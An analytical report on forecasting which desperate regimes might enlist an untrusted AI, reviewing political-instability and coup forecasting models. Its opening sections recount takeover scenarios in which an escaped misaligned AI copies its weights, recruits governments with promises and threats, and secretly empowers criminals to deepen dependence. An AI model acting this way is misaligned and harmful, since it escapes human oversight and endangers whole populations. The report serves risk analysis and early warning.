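# Forecasting regime desperation as an early warning of reckless AI enlistment

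## Why a losing regime might turn to an AI it does not trust

Forecasting regime desperation means predicting which rulers or armed factions will expect to lose power soon and to suffer severely when they do. Political scientists already build statistical models of coups and civil wars, and military analysts look for signs that an army is about to break. Very capable AI would give such forecasts a new use, because a ruler who otherwise faces ruin may accept help from an AI system he has no good reason to trust. The harm could reach far beyond his own country. Outsiders who saw this coming would have some time to offer him a way out or to keep the AI out of his reach.

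### Shulman's scenario

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described the bargain. In his scenario, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, escapes their control and copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to machines elsewhere. It is clever but physically weak, since humans can still destroy the servers it runs on, so it looks for human partners. Shulman expected it to find them among countries that lag in AI or stand outside the world system. He gave North Korea as an example of an isolated state, and Russia and China as great powers that might be behind. The AI asks for server farms and for workers to build robots, and in return it offers technology that would let the country catch up.

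Shulman granted that there would be "trust issues", but he thought a good seller could overcome them, because a buyer could check the benefits of some goods at once, and because a leader who refused would have to consider that another government might accept.

Patel could picture an AI fooling a government by posing as a criminal gang that needed servers, but he wondered who would be "stupid enough" to knowingly help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the AI could say it bore humans no hostility and that treating its helpers well afterwards would take few of its resources, which is not an absurd claim. It could also threaten leaders personally. Shulman also pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local groups with grievances against the empire made up most of the attacking force. The Spaniards gradually subjugated those allies too.

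The Aztec case is good evidence that a newcomer with a technological edge can recruit the enemies of an existing power. It is weaker evidence about the rulers of states, because the Spaniards' allies had little idea how such alliances tend to end, whereas a head of state who gets an offer from an escaped AI will at least have heard of the danger.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes an AI seeking support from governments that distrust it. In the scenario, the United States shuts down a system called Agent-4 after tests suggest that it is misaligned, but copies have already escaped. Agent-4 leaks its weights online, so that any government with enough computing power can run it, and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It concedes that they are right not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United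 States even less, because Washington plans to build a superintelligence and reduce every other country to a client state. It promises to let its hosts see everything it does and to give them an off switch. The United States responds by threatening sanctions and offering to share 15% of American AI computing power among countries that accept inspections.

Over a dozen countries in the story turn the Americans down, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They begin cautiously, giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 then secretly strengthens hackers, terrorists and criminal syndicates, because desperate governments will hand over more. As war approaches, many of its hosts put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* is fiction and assumes that these governments would be willing, so it can't settle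 Patel's doubt. But it does show how the doubt might be misplaced. The governments at first agree only to something small, not to helping an AI build an army, and their need grows afterwards, partly because of what the AI does.

### Untrusted AI, enlistment and desperation

An untrusted AI is one whose goals its user cannot verify and whose obedience the user cannot count on. An escaped system like Agent-4 fits this definition, and so may a stolen model, a freely downloadable one, or one that a regime's own engineers rushed into service. Such a system may not be hostile, but according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), people without insight into an AI's inner reasoning are unlikely to learn whether it pursues the right goals until they have put it to work.

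Rulers have dealt with allies whose motives they could not read, but they could generally punish a human ally who cheated. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that nobody could deter or threaten a rogue AI. Shulman argued that threats might fail because training constantly creates and destroys copies of a system, so the goals that survive training probably include little concern for any single copy.

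Enlistment means giving an untrusted AI resources, access or authority in return for help against human rivals. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that a government at war might give an AI sensitive military data, the power to issue commands, or permission to act without human approval. Each makes a later betrayal worse, because data helps a hostile system understand its surroundings, command gives it the means to act, and the lack of human approval makes warning signs easier to miss. They think the temptation is strongest in fragile states after long wars, where AI can replace officials and officers the government has lost.

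A leader is desperate when they expect to lose power soon and to suffer severely for it. A prime minister far behind in the polls expects to lose power but is not desperate in this sense, because they will retire safely on a pension.

### Gambling for resurrection

Desperate leaders are prone to what political scientists call gambling for resurrection, which means choosing a risky course with a poor average result because only an unlikely success would save them. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) derives the effect from a formal model of a head of state and the public. The leader knows far more than the public about a foreign war, so the public cannot judge whether the decision to fight was sensible at the time. It judges by the outcome and removes leaders whose wars go badly. That rule discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also leads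 a losing leader to fight on in a war that a well-informed public would end, because he would lose office if he stopped.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) showed that a leader may gamble even when everyone knows how the war stands. In the model, the war's outcome is a number x between 0 and 1, with higher values better for the leader's country. The leader stays in office if more than half of a group of n supporters back him. He cares only about office, valuing keeping it at 1 and losing it at 0. When each supporter backs him with probability x, his chance of staying is roughly Φ[√n(x − ½)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Plotted against x, this chance forms an S-shaped curve, and that shape produces the gambling.

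Suppose a leader has 200 supporters and his war is heading for an outcome of 0.4. If he settles on those terms, he has about an 8% chance of keeping office. A coin toss between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average outcome but raises his chance to about 25%, because he had little chance left to lose if the result was bad. When the war is heading for 0.6, settling gives him about a 92% chance, and a coin toss between 0.5 and 0.7 gives him only 75%. A leader's willingness to gamble can therefore change with his position in the war even if his temperament stays the same.

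The same reasoning applies to factions. *Rebel Tactics*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, models an insurgency in which rebel leaders close to defeat continue irregular warfare for longer than their short-term interest warrants, hoping that economic or military circumstances will improve, especially when those circumstances are volatile. Prorok (2013), in a dissertation on how civil wars end, argues that this incentive applies mainly to leaders whom followers and opponents hold responsible for the war, because they expect punishment. Which leaders actually gamble when they are losing is an empirical question, and Germany in 1917 and 1918 is the case to examine.

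### When the bargain is worth it to the leader

Enlisting an untrusted AI is this sort of gamble, with an extra way to lose. The rule below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented rather than estimated.

Suppose a leader values staying in power at 1 and being ruined at 0, whether by rivals or by the AI. Let p be his chance of survival without the AI, q his chance with its help if it stays loyal, and b the chance that it betrays him. He accepts the AI's help when (1 − b) × q is greater than p, so he will tolerate any betrayal risk below 1 − p/q.

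If an AI would raise a leader's chance of survival from 60% to 90%, he would accept up to a 33% risk that it betrays him. If it would raise his chance from 5% to 50%, he would accept up to a 90% risk, which means he would use an AI even if he expected it to turn on him.

A leader will accept less risk of betrayal by the AI if losing to his rivals is bearable. Suppose he has a safe exit, a way to give up power without death, prison or ruin. If it stays open even after defeat and he values it at 0.4, carrying on without the AI is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.43. Using the AI, if it stays loyal, is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.70. The highest risk of betrayal he will accept therefore falls from 90% to 39%.

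| Survival without the AI | Survival with a loyal AI | Value of losing to rivals | Highest betrayal risk he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0 | 33% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.4 | 19% |
| 5% | 50% | 0 | 90% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.4 | 39% |

If the weak leader loses the option of exile once he fights on, he compares a certain 0.4 with (1 − b) × 0.5, and the highest b he will accept drops to 20%. An exile offer with a deadline therefore does more to deter him from enlisting the AI than a standing offer, if he believes both the offer and the deadline.

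This partly answers Patel, because a leader in a bad enough position could accept the deal without being stupid. Shulman's point about other buyers also changes the calculation. If the leader with a 60% chance expects a rival to take the deal when he declines it, his chance without the AI may fall to 30%, and the highest betrayal risk he would accept then doubles to 67%.

The leader's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. His ruin counts as 0 whether he falls alone or takes his country and its neighbours with him. His subjects, who may care little whether he stays in office, would see almost any betrayal risk as pure loss. Some leaders do care what happens to their families or nation after them, and the rule can allow for that by scoring betrayal below ruin. If betrayal scores −0.5, the weak leader's limit falls from 90% to 45%.

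Leaders may not reason like this. Kempkey and colleagues' argument depends on leaders fearing defeat more than they fear misaligned AI, but they concede that war could have the opposite effect, because commanders may prefer slower and more predictable systems where a failure would be devastating. The rule leaves room for such caution among leaders who still have a fair chance, since they have the most to lose from an unreliable ally, but much less among leaders who have almost no chance.

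The experimental evidence is thin, and it points to a different flaw. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated technology race chose between safe and unsafe development. The state of the race explained their unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk did. That supports watching a leader's position rather than his personality. But the rule assumes that he weighs the risk of betrayal, and these players hardly responded to the size of the risk. A losing leader may accept more risk than his own calculation would justify. The players didn't face prison or death, though, and nobody knows whether such stakes would make them weigh the danger more or less carefully.

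### What a warning must detect

The rule gives four conditions for enlistment, and a warning has to cover all of them. The leader must expect defeat, which means a low p. He must expect a harsh fate afterwards, with no safe exit. A capable AI must be within reach, or q is no higher than p and he gains nothing by enlisting one. And he must believe that its help is worth the risk, which depends on his estimate of b.

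All four depend on what the leader believes, and he can be wrong in either direction. A dictator whose generals lie to him may still expect to win a month before he flees. Another may be sure he will be tried in The Hague when his rivals would let him go. An outside forecaster estimates the actual danger to the regime, and that estimate can stand in for the leader's view only while the two roughly agree.

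It is uncertain whether most of the world's weaker regimes will gain access to AI. All of Kempkey and colleagues' loss-of-control pathways require that access, and they decline to forecast when it will come. They name two routes to it, the spread of systems through arms races and battlefield testing, and the release of models that anyone can download. A third would be an AI that offers itself to a regime, as in Shulman's scenario. Kempkey and colleagues also cite recent loss-of-control incidents, including a security incident during a model evaluation that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, so a system escaping its developer's control is no longer purely hypothetical.

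A leader's belief about the risk of betrayal is the hardest condition to observe, partly because no expert can tell him the right answer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* adds that misalignment and superior strength do not guarantee catastrophe. A system that still has to compete with other AIs for what humans produce may have reason to treat its humans tolerably, and their prospects are worst when it has no long-term stake in them. A leader who wants to believe that his AI ally still needs him can therefore find credible grounds for doing so. The AI can give him more, and Shulman expected it to argue better than any human negotiator.

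### How to judge a warning

Forecasters grade warnings with a few standard measures. Suppose an analyst watches 100 governments for a year. In January the analyst warns that 10 of them may fall, and by the end of the year 4 have fallen, including 3 of those 10. The base rate, which is how often an event happens among all the cases watched, is 4%. Recall, the share of events that a method flagged beforehand, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision, the share of a method's warnings that were followed by the event, is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event, so for a government that fell in September it is eight months.

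Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. Someone who never warned of anything would have been right about 96 governments out of 100. The analyst, with one missed fall and seven false alarms, was right about only 92, but is still more useful for having warned of three of the four falls.

Precision falls sharply when events are rare. Suppose an analyst with the same skill, who catches three events in four and wrongly flags 7 of every 96 governments that are in no danger, forecasts something that happens only once in a thousand country-years. Over 4,000 country-years there would be 4 events. The analyst would catch 3 and raise about 291 false alarms, for a precision of 1%. Enlistment of an untrusted AI is likely to be rarer than the fall of a government because it needs four conditions at once.

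Low precision may be tolerable if responding to a false alarm does little harm. Quietly offering asylum to ten frightened presidents would do little harm even if seven of them were never going to fall, whereas sanctions or a raid on a data centre would do a great deal. Successful responses also make the forecasts look less accurate, because if a leader accepts asylum and never approaches the AI, the warning counts as a false alarm.

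Forecasters have no agreed list of past AI enlistments from which to compute these figures. They can compute them for the fall of governments, coups and military collapses, which gives a first measure of how well anyone can predict when a regime will expect defeat.

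## The Political Instability Task Force model

The US government began funding forecasts of this kind in 1994, when it set up the State Failure Task Force at the urging of Vice President Al Gore. The group, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, was made up of academics who consulted for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). They studied which states were vulnerable to collapse or civil war, and why. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, traced the demand for such models to the poor record of the country experts on whom intelligence agencies had relied since the Second World War. Officials wanted a warning early enough to plan preventive action before mass violence started.

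The Task Force's best-known result is from 2010. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, reported that four variables were enough to predict instability in a country two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. The researchers had expected to need many variables and a separate model for each kind of crisis. The 80% figure is correct, but it is much less informative than it seems for anyone who has to act on a warning.

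### What counts as an onset

The researchers looked for instability onsets in every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. An onset is the first year of a civil war, a collapse of state authority or a sharp turn away from democracy.

The researchers counted a conflict as a civil war if it involved state forces, killed at least 100 people a year and caused at least 1,000 deaths in total. They defined a sharp turn away from democracy as a fall of at least six points within three years on the Polity scale, which rates political institutions on 21 points from full autocracy to full democracy. They also counted the collapse of central authority, as in Somalia, the seizure of power by radical revolutionaries, as in Cuba in 1959, and the contested break-up of a state, as in the Soviet Union in 1991. Genocide and political mass killing counted too, but they nearly always followed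 another crisis. The researchers treated crises less than five years apart in the same country as one episode. That left 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9%.

These definitions describe the condition of a state, which can be quite different from its ruler's prospects. Some onsets on the list mark a ruler gaining power, with no sign that he was about to fall. They include South Korea in October 1972, when President Park Chung-hee declared martial law and took near-unlimited powers, and Belarus from April 1995, when Alexander Lukashenko was extending his powers. The definitions also leave out many cases in which a ruler did fall. A peaceful transition to democracy doesn't count, even if the dictator didn't want it. A coup by one autocrat against another usually doesn't either, because the country's Polity score hardly changes.

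### Matching onsets with stable countries

Because onsets are so rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. It compares people who fell ill with similar people who did not, and looks for earlier differences between them. Goldstone and colleagues had to drop episodes in new states and those that began too early to have reliable prior data, which left 117 onsets. For each onset, they randomly picked three stable countries from the same region and year for comparison, 351 in all.

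If instability began in a sub-Saharan African country in 1969, the researchers chose three others in the region that had been stable at least from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they stood in 1967. Matching by region and year kept the model from simply reflecting that Africa had more wars than Europe, or that some decades were bloodier than others. The researchers drew the stable countries three times and got almost the same results each time.

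They then fitted a conditional logistic regression. In its standard form, each country gets a score *s*, which is a weighted sum of its characteristics. Within a matched group, the chance that country *i* is the one with the onset is e^sᵢ divided by the sum of e^s over the whole group. Fitting finds the weights that make the real onsets as probable as possible. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a characteristic has weight *b*, having it multiplies a country's odds of an onset by e^b, which is called the odds ratio.

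Multiplying the odds by 37 multiplies the probability by about 37 only when the starting and resulting probabilities are both tiny. If a country has a 0.5% chance of an onset and its odds rise 37-fold, its chance becomes about 16%. Even a very large odds ratio can therefore leave a country far more likely to stay stable than not.

The model measures all the characteristics two years before the onset, which gives it a two-year lead time. The researchers also tried one year, which made the model slightly more accurate, and four years, which lowered its accuracy to 75%. The small loss in accuracy is good for planners who want more time, but it also shows that the model identifies conditions that last for years and gives little indication of when a crisis will start.

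### The four variables

The researchers kept a variable only if it helped distinguish unstable countries from stable ones. They kept four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against at least one minority.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio, all onsets (95% interval) | Civil wars only | Regime changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
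| Full autocracy | 1 (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16) | 7.0 | 17 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 (13.5–101) | 28.5 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 (2.2–18) | 2.7 | 13 |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (0.7–10) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| High infant mortality (75th against 25th percentile) | 6.6 (2.9–15) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbours | 22 (3.4–142) | 16.7 | 1.1 |
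| State-led discrimination | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Infant mortality, measured against the world average for the year, is a proxy for poverty and weak government. The threshold of four neighbours is less extreme than it looks, since about half of all countries have at least four neighbours and 11 of the 117 onsets met the threshold. The researchers tried other thresholds and kept this one because it classified the cases most accurately.

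Many of the factors scholars had used to explain civil wars, including economic growth, inflation, ethnic diversity, oil exports and mountainous terrain, added nothing once the model included the four variables. Neither did the number of years a leader had spent in office. On the same data, the four variables classified about 82% of cases correctly, compared with about 71% for the variables from a well-known civil war model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin.

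Regime type mattered most. The researchers sorted countries by two Polity component scores, which rate how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can take part in politics. Full autocracies, such as North Korea, China and Saudi Arabia, have no real competition for chief executive and suppress participation. Partial autocracies allow either competition or participation, but not both. Singapore held competitive elections but tightly controlled participation, while Jordan allowed substantial participation but did not choose its chief executive competitively. Partial democracies choose their leaders in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully fair or participation is not well organised. Full democracies, such as Costa Rica, have fully fair elections and well-organised participation.

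The researchers split the partial democracies by whether they had factionalism, in which polarised blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. They gave Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples of factionalism. The odds of an onset of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with factionalism as in full autocracies.

Goldstone and colleagues argued that most states have aggrieved groups who might rebel, but that a united and competent government can defeat any of them. Rebellions succeed where the elite is divided. A factional partial democracy divides the elite and makes it compete for everything at once, under rules too weak to protect the loser. Factional partial democracy is the variable in the model closest to desperation, because politicians who expect the winner to take everything have more reason to fear losing office.

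Some of the gap comes from the definitions, though. A full autocracy sits near the bottom of the Polity scale and has little room to fall six points, so it can hardly undergo the most common kind of regime change. This helps explain the ratio of 157 for regime changes, which is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 21 to 1,164. It can't explain the ratio of 28.5 for civil wars, since a low Polity score doesn't prevent a state from having a civil war.

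### The test on 1995–2004

Goldstone and colleagues tested the model as if an analyst had been using it in 1994. They estimated the weights from data up to that year, ranked the world's eligible countries by risk using their characteristics in 1993, and checked which ones had onsets in 1995. They repeated this one year at a time up to 2004, re-estimating the weights each time. They counted a ranking in the top fifth as an alarm.

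| | Onset two years later | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Lower four fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |

The model caught 18 of 21 onsets, a recall of 86%. It also raised 233 false alarms, so its precision was about 7% (18 of 251 alarms). The alarms were still informative, because an onset was about four times as likely in the top fifth of country-years as in the average country-year in the test, which had a 1.7% chance.

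Most of the imprecision comes from flagging the top fifth of country-years. With 251 alarms and only 21 onsets, even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of 8%. The top tenth, about 125 country-years, held 14 of the 21 onsets, which gives a higher precision of 11% and a recall of 67%.

These figures seem to conflict with Goldstone's statement, about the same research, that roughly 90% of countries in the highest tenth of risk had a crisis within two years. The 90% comes from matched samples, which the researchers built so that one country-year in four was an onset. In the real world fewer than two in a hundred were, so many more stable countries fall in the top tenth and the share drops to 11%. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent scholarly evaluation of the Task Force's forecasts, had dealt with this sort of problem, and Goldstone and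 colleagues applied King and Zeng's correction before they ranked countries. A policymaker who read only the headline accuracy would not have known how many alarms would be false.

Some of the false alarms were for countries that did break down, but in a later year. A country that stayed in the top fifth from 1995 and broke down in 2000 would have counted as five false alarms and one correct one. The researchers estimated that almost half the countries entering the top tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. This agrees with the test, because an 11% chance each year compounds to about 45% over five years and 70% over ten. Odds like these could help someone plan foreign aid, but not decide in March whether a president will be looking for an AI ally by summer.

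Goldstone thought that better data would not fully solve the problem of timing. In a moderately unstable country, he argued, a crisis depends on a trigger that nobody can predict, such as an assassination or a rigged election. He recommended combining the model with the judgement of country experts, who study the motives of particular people. According to *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal, quantitative methods had helped to warn of crises but had not helped to develop policies, plans or strategies for them.

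The test was also easier than it looks. The researchers estimated the weights without later data, but they had chosen the four variables, the five regime types and the threshold of four neighbours while working with data up to 2003, which already included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model placed three of the four new onsets in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to be strong evidence.

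### The dispute over factionalism

The sharpest objection to the model concerns its strongest variable, factionalism. Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, pointed out that Polity's definition of factional politics describes competition that is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and that may, at the extreme, show itself in rival governments and civil war. If coders call a country factional partly because people are already fighting, the model is partly using violence to predict violence.

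Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to the model. Factionalism's odds ratio should then have dropped sharply if the variable were only a proxy for unrest, but neither the ratio nor the model's overall accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that the variable captures a particular relationship between political elites.

The reply answers Vreeland's point about violence fairly well but does not address hindsight. Much of Polity's coding was done long after the years it describes, and a coder who knows that a country collapsed in 1997 may judge its politics in 1995 to be more factional than an observer would have at the time. Adding a measure of riots and strikes cannot correct for that.

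The coding of the United States shows how much such a judgement can affect the model's estimate. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity scores, began to code American political competition as factional in 2016, and it says the Task Force model then put the country at high risk of instability. Under the model's odds ratios, moving from full democracy to partial democracy with factionalism multiplies a country's odds of instability by about 14 if nothing else changes. The Center later recorded an attempted coup on 6 January 2021 and a successful one on 20 January 2025, the day an elected president took office. Other coders could reasonably have decided differently each time. Because the Center judged both the warning sign and the events it was supposed to predict, the warning's apparent success is hard to assess.

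### Accuracy after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, retested the model on more years of data. They found that its predictive power varied greatly over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It performed relatively poorly in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings of 2011 did not account for the decline on their own, they found, although the uprisings broke out in autocracies that the model would have rated as fairly safe.

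The drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. Goldstone and colleagues had seen the data up to 2003 when they chose their variables, so some loss of accuracy on later years was to be expected. But that would have raised the model's accuracy in all the decades they used, and would not by itself explain why accuracy peaked in the last of them. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. They found similar problems in other researchers' forecasts of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, which supports their view.

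The second explanation is more worrying for anyone hoping to forecast the use of AI by desperate rulers. A forecaster can guard against overfitting by holding back data for testing, but has no equivalent precaution if regimes begin to fall for new reasons, and capable AI could well create such reasons.

### Rulers outside the forecast

Even at its peak, the model left out many of the rulers who matter most here. Goldstone and colleagues forecast onsets only in countries with no episode already under way. This excluded the 18 countries they listed as having open episodes at the end of 2003, among them Afghanistan, Colombia, Iraq, Somalia and Sudan.

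Excluding countries already in crisis made sense for the original purpose, since nobody needs advance warning of a war that has already begun, but it removes most leaders who are losing a war. Mobutu Sese Seko fled Zaire in May 1997, Saddam Hussein lost Baghdad in April 2003, and Charles Taylor left Liberia for exile that August. All three fell during the decade of the test, but none of their falls is among its 21 onsets, because the researchers list Zaire as in continuous crisis from 1992, Iraq from 1980 and Liberia from 1985. Iraq's new government hanged Saddam, and an international court later sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison. A forecaster would most want to measure the fear of defeat in leaders like these.

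The Political Instability Task Force (2018) list records a single episode of instability in Afghanistan that began in April 1978 and was still ongoing 40 years later. Because the model does not make forecasts for countries already in an episode, its rules would have produced no forecast for Kabul in 2021. To cover such countries, a forecaster would have to judge which side is losing an existing war, and infant mortality and regime type are unlikely to help much with that.

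Full autocracies are a harder problem, because the model covers them and gives them the lowest odds of instability of any regime type, though the gap between them and full democracies is too small to be statistically reliable. North Korea, which Carl Shulman named as a possible partner for an escaped AI, is one of the researchers' examples of a full autocracy. It has only three land neighbours, so the variable for wars in four or more neighbouring states could never apply to it.

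The model's low risk rating for full autocracies is right on average, since they seldom break down. But when one does, its ruler is likely to have made enemies who will not let him retire, and a leader without a safe exit has reason to accept a much higher risk of betrayal by an AI. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya fitted the description of a full autocracy, and its institutions had looked much the same for many quiet years before the uprising of 2011, which ended in his death. Because the model's variables change slowly, a closed regime can go from secure to collapsing within months while its score stays the same.

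Even a correct forecast of civil war is only a rough guide to whether a ruler expects to lose power, because civil war often leaves the government in place. The model also does not measure what would happen to him if he lost power, or whether he could get access to a capable AI.

### The Task Force since 2012

George Mason University housed the Task Force's data until 2012, the year Jack Goldstone left the group. The university's *Political Instability Task Force* page now directs readers to the Center for Systemic Peace, led by Monty Marshall, who co-authored the 2010 model. The US government funded the Center's Polity scores until 29 February 2020. By the Center's account, the funding ended after a Task Force consultant, Michael Ward, had written an algorithm to score countries automatically. The Center realised that its new scores would be used to check the algorithm's, and it withheld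 further updates until it could find other funding.

Most of the public data stop at about that point. On the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*, the Task Force's list of crises, the Polity scores and the record of armed conflicts all end in 2018, though the list of coups runs to 2021. The Task Force also sponsored a monthly record of the deliberate killing of civilians, Parus Analytics' *Political Instability Task Force Worldwide Atrocities Dataset*, which ends in February 2020. Its compilers have suspended updates.

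The Task Force has continued to fund some research, including work on software that extracts political events from news reports. Newer machine-learning models have taken over much of the public forecasting. An outsider who wanted to run the 2010 model in 2026 would have to take eight years of data on regime types and neighbouring wars from other sources or code them afresh. The result would be a somewhat different model whose accuracy nobody has measured. If the CIA still makes forecasts with its own version, it does not publish them.

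## Forecasting coups

Coup forecasts fill two gaps in the Task Force model. They cover the overthrow of one autocrat by another, which the model usually doesn't count as an onset of instability, and they still estimate the risk of a coup in countries already at war. Coups are also closer to what a ruler fears, because a successful one removes him from office, while a civil war may not.

### What counts as a coup

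Most coup forecasters train their models on a list maintained by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, so the list excludes governments that fall to rebels. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counts 491 coups on that list in 97 countries from 1950 to September 2023. Almost exactly half succeeded. The average fell from 12 a year in the 1960s to 3 a year in the 2010s, but there were 15 coups in 2020–23, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa.

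The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois has a broader list of 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. The conspiracies matter for desperation because a ruler who uncovers a plot may be badly frightened even if nobody carries it out. They are also the hardest events to verify, since the evidence often comes from the government that claims to be the victim. The latest version of the list adds new events, and the Cline Center withdrew the data files of the previous version, which had wrongly labelled one event a conspiracy. A forecast's measured precision depends partly on which list the forecaster uses to score it.

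### Predictors

Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, used the leader's time in power, whether the leader had come to office democratically, and the type of government to forecast coups. They also used economic growth, population, infant mortality and the spread of mobile phones and the internet.

Cebotari and colleagues used a model with 55 variables and found that lasting weaknesses, such as poverty, a young population, poor governance and a recent coup, make a country prone to coups. An economic slump, a jump in food prices or a worsening conflict raises the risk further, most of all in countries with those weaknesses.

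*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by graduate students at the London School of Economics, covered 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and gave the economy a smaller role. Growth, inflation and poverty predicted little on their own. The army's influence over the government was more than six times as important as the next most important variable, and countries that had had a coup in the previous five years faced a risk about 10 percentage points higher. The two studies may be more compatible than they look, because the students think a slump becomes dangerous when the government can no longer pay its soldiers.

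The two studies differ more on timing. The students found that rapid changes in a country's condition predict coups better than long-run levels do, whereas Cebotari and colleagues say their model relies more on lasting differences between countries than on recent shocks. If the students are right, a model could give some indication of when a coup will come. The students cite Haiti, where the estimated risk in 2024 was fairly low but 1.57 standard deviations above the country's own average, weeks before what they count as a coup. That rise is modest, though. If each country's risk followed a normal distribution, about nine of the 150 countries would exceed that threshold in any given year.

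Forecasters mostly accept that they can rank countries by coup risk but can't predict when a coup will happen. The variables they use change slowly, and Cebotari and colleagues deliberately left out triggers, which they consider close to random. Their example is Niger in July 2023, where the coup reportedly began because the president was dismissing the head of his guard. Plotters also hide their plans, as the German broadcaster DW pointed out in a report on the recent African coups.

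Monthly forecasts are also difficult because events are so rare. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, had only 45 events to learn from in up to 168 countries over 13 years, fewer than two per thousand country-months. They used split-population models, which assume that some countries are not at risk and estimate how long the others are likely to go without an event.

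### CoupCast

The best-known public forecast was CoupCast, which Curtis Bell developed at One Earth Future, a nonprofit. Every month, it estimated the chance of a coup against each of the world's national leaders. In 2019, The Economist's *How to predict a coup* described it as perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of its kind.

Bell also created CoupCast's main dataset, REIGN (Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance), which follows more than 2,300 leaders in 201 countries from January 1950. By April 2019 One Earth Future had recorded over 130,000 leader-months. CoupCast had only about 600 coups and attempts to learn from, according to *Predicting Regime Change*, a short article on the project. If its training data was about as large as REIGN, roughly one leader-month in 200 contained a coup or attempt.

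CoupCast combined two models. One was a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and pools their answers. The other was a set of regressions. The team trained these on 1950–74, used them to predict 1975, added those predictions to the data and retrained them for 1976, and so on to the present. Both models worked with the logarithm of the probability, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counted as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. A generalised additive model then merged the two estimates. It fits a curve to each input and adds the curves, so the weight on each estimate can vary with its size.

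*Predicting Regime Change* reports that the two models were about equally good and that combining them was much more accurate than using either alone. Combining models does not always help that much. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017), the technical note to Ward and Beger's forecast, describes averaging a random forest with a regression that discards weak predictors, but the averaging made little difference.

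The monthly estimates were less current than they looked. According to One Earth Future's *Version Notes*, the log of changes to the data, rainfall figures were updated in most months, but figures for economic output and infant mortality depended on occasional releases from the IMF and the World Bank, and the team projected some missing values forward. In December 2019 and January 2020, it updated only the data on leaders and elections. Much of the month-to-month change in the estimates could therefore come from the electoral calendar.

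Mali shows how election dates can mislead a forecast. In *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*, Reyna and Ben Hammou noticed that the country's estimated risk peaked in October 2021 and February 2022. They thought the peaks probably came from CoupCast's sensitivity to election dates, but the coups of 2020 and 2021 had already led to both elections being cancelled.

In May 2022 CoupCast ranked Mali second in the world for coup risk, behind Sudan, and in June it ranked Mali first. On 17 May the junta announced that it had foiled a coup attempt on the night of 11 May. Observers doubted this, because the announcement was vague and nobody had reported troop movements. The May ranking counts as a success only if the junta's claim was true.

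One Earth Future handed CoupCast to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Its executive director had come to doubt that the forecasts could meaningfully affect policy, according to *Predicting Regime Change*. Powell now directs CoupCast at the University of Kentucky, and his page on it still describes a relaunch planned for spring 2025. The public estimates end in August 2021, and collection of the REIGN data also stopped that year.

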